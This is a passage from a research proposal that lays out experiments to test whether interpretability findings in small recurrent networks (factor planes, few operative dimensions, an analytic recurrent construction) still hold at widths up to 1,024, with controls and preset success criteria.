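With two tasks, this makes 3,200 networks, slightly fewer than Huang and colleagues trained. The widest networks would take much more compute, because a recurrent step at width 1,024 requires 64 times as many multiplications as one at width 128.

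For measurements that are percentages, the law should describe the shortfall from 100 per cent. Suppose an intervention works 98 per cent as well as predicted at width 16 and 96 per cent at width 128. The shortfall has doubled over an eightfold increase in width, so the law predicts a shortfall of 8 per cent at width 1,024. A result of 92 per cent would confirm the trend, while a result of 60 per cent would mean that the trend in the small networks did not extend to the larger one.

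**Factor structure.** The vary-one test uses half of the symbol combinations to find a plane for each factor. On the other half, the researchers swap the activity in one plane, as Ehrlich and colleagues did in transformers, and let the network run for ten more steps. They measure how much of the gap to the exact predictions each swap closes, and how much it changes the predictions for other factors. Each factor gets two dimensions at every width, so the map cannot use more dimensions in wider networks. An untrained network and a random plane serve as controls.

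To test the claim that a network relies on few inner products, researchers should find the smallest number of operative dimensions that keeps the loss within 1 per cent of the original on sequences twice as long as those in training. If the network carries forward only its separate beliefs and stores them in planes, this number should be about two per factor. Researchers should then subtract the initial weights and repeat the measurement on the learned change alone.

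**Analytic construction.** After the inputs stop, the researchers replace the trained recurrent matrix with $VAV^{+}$. $A$ is the small matrix from the formula, $V$ maps its coordinates to the network's hidden units, and $V^{+}$ maps them back. They fit $V$ on half of the possible series and measure accuracy on the rest. As a control, they replace $A$ with a random rotation and refit $V$. As a second check, they use the formula's eigenvalues, which for a series of four vectors should lie at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, with two at each angle.

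The results would count as follows:

| Claim | Survival at width 1,024 | Gradual decay | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor structure | Swaps close at least 90% of the gap and barely affect other factors | Swaps close less than 90%, as the small widths predicted, but still do better than the controls | Swaps do no better than the controls, or far worse than predicted |
| Few inner products | The number depends on the factors and not on width ($b$ close to 0) | The number grows more slowly than width ($b$ between 0 and 1), as predicted | The number stays at a constant share of the width ($b$ close to 1), or jumps above the predicted range |
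| Analytic construction | Accuracy is within 1 point of the trained network's, and the angles match | Accuracy falls with width as predicted, but stays above the control | Accuracy is no better than the control's, or far below the prediction |

The cut-offs of 90 per cent and 1 point are arbitrary, so the researchers should fix them before training. They should also report results separately for the two strengths of feature learning. If a claim holds at only one strength, then whether it holds doesn't depend on width alone.

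A later version could use natural text with a variable that researchers control. Zhang and Marin-Llobet's documents, for example, switch language every three sentences, so the language is known at every point. Researchers could train single-layer networks of several widths on such documents and run the same swap test on realistic data, at least for the structure they had chosen.
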